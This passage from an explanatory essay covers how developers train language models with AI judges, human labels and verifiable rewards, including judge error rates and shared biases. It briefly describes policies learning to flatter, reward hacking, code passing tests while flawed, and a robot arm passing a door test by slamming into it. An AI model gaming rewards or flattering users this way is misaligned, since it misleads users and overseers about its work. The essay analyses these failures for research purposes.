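where v measures the complexity of the possible policies. (A further term covers errors in estimating w.) Extra AI labels reduce only the first part. If the judge disagrees with people on a quarter of pairs, each human label counts for as much as four would without the judge. But with a fixed number of human labels, the second part never reaches zero.

Their experiments support the method less strongly than the theory does. To imitate a poor judge, they reversed 40% of the labels at random, then supplied correct labels for 20% of the pairs. On film reviews, the corrected method beat the starting model in 93.3% of comparisons, compared with 83.9% for simply mixing the labels and 96.1% for using only correct labels. But the method is meant to remove consistent bias, not random mistakes, and the "correct" labels for these reviews came from GPT-4o mini instead of people.

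Human raters are inconsistent and biased too. They often contradict their own earlier choices, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies in which people and models shared several biases. Reward models trained on human labels favour longer answers, and people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with them. Human labels therefore shouldn't be treated as perfect, but shared biases also make AI judges harder to check. If people and AI judges both prefer flattery, they will agree with each other while the policy learns to flatter. The correction by Xia and colleagues would not fix this, because it treats human preference as the standard.

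Extra human raters can average out random differences, but asking one model judge the same question again mostly repeats its error. Using different models may not fix this, because they can share biases learned from similar data.

Another reply is that judges are improving. A larger judge gave better results in Guo and colleagues' experiments. In *RLTHF*, reward models that started with GPT-4o mini's labels were 2.6 and 5.6 points less accurate than those that started with GPT-4o's. After people had labelled 10% of the data, the differences were 0.4 and −0.2 points, so targeted human labels made the choice of judge much less important. Current models are stronger than either and probably make fewer mistakes, but developers still need human labels to measure how often they are wrong.

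That check can be small. If a judge agrees with people about 75% of the time, around 800 human labels are enough to estimate the rate to within 3 percentage points. Checking ten kinds of prompt separately to the same precision would take 8,000. The developer also has to repeat the check on new responses, because a judge that is reliable on early responses may miss faults in those of a later policy.

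### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks need no preference judgements. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run tests on code, and the result becomes the reward. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The check takes no human time per response, and its results do not become outdated because the program can test each new response as the policy generates it.

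Shen and colleagues at ByteDance found that such checks resisted reward hacking better than the two model-based rewards they tried. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well. The advantage is greatest in mathematics and coding, where users mainly want a correct answer and preference labels would mostly record which answer looked right.

People still have to write the problems, solutions and tests. A check on the final answer can reward a correct result reached by faulty reasoning, and code can pass every test while being hard to read or failing in cases the tests don't cover. If the policy solves only 1% of the problems early in training, nearly every response gets the same score, so the policy has little to learn from.

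The same limits apply to robots. A sensor can confirm whether a door is open or closed, but PEBBLE's robot arm could pass a test for a closed door by slamming into it. No sensor reading defines an elegant backflip. Summaries, advice, tone and most questions of harm have no correct answer to compare with, so a program can check at most a few properties, such as length or format. People, or a model whose judgement people have checked, then have to judge which response is better.
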